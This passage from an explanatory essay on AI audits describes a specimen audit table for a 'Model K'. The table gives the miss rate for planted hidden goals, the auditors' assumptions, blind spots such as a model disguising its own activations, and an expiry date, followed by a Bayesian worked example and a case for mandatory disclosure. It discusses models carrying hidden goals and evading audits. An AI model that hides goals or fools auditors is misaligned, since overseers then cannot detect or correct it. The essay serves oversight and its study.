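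| Tested miss rate | Colleagues of the auditors planted 60 different goals, each in its own copy of the model. The auditors missed 9, or 15 percent, so the true miss rate for such goals is probably below 25 percent. They wrongly accused 6 of 60 harmless copies. |
| Assumptions | The earlier version is genuine. Hidden goals leave traces in activations similar to those of the planted goals. |
| What the auditors could not detect | Goals that both versions share. Goals that appear only in situations the auditors did not test. Deception by a model that can disguise its own activations. |
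| Expiry | 3 September 2027, or earlier if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools, or learns that one of the methods does not work. |

The 25 percent figure is a one-sided 95 percent upper bound, calculated like the one for the perfect score of 60 out of 60. The expiry date follows Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. They point out that a developer can change a system's risk without retraining it, for example by relaxing a filter or connecting the model to a new tool.

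A reader could use these numbers. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Model K has a hidden goal like the planted ones. A method that misses 15 percent of such goals and wrongly accuses 10 percent of harmless models would bring the chance down to about 1.8 percent if it found nothing:

(10% × 15%) ÷ (10% × 15% + 90% × 90%) ≈ 1.8%

Now suppose the hidden goal came from ordinary training and the method misses 90 percent of goals like that. The same clean verdict would leave the chance at 10 percent:

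(10% × 90%) ÷ (10% × 90% + 90% × 90%) = 10%

The method clears 90 percent of harmless models and also 90 percent of models with this kind of goal, so clearing Model K gives no evidence of which kind it is. The auditors do not know the second figure, so the specimen says they "may" miss most such goals. A company deciding whether to let Model K run its payments would learn more from that clause than from the rest of the table.

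Some of the detail, particularly the list of methods and untested situations, could help a dishonest developer hide things from the next audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. The summary should keep the miss rate, the undetectable cases and the expiry date, in general terms where necessary, because readers need them and they reveal little about how to cheat.

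Most people will see only the launch page, so the statement of what the audit can miss has to fit there too. "Outside auditors found no hidden goals, using methods that missed 9 of 60 planted ones" is short, and an ordinary customer can understand it. A developer would have little reason to print it voluntarily while a rival advertises the most aligned model, so disclosure would probably require a rule that applies to all developers.
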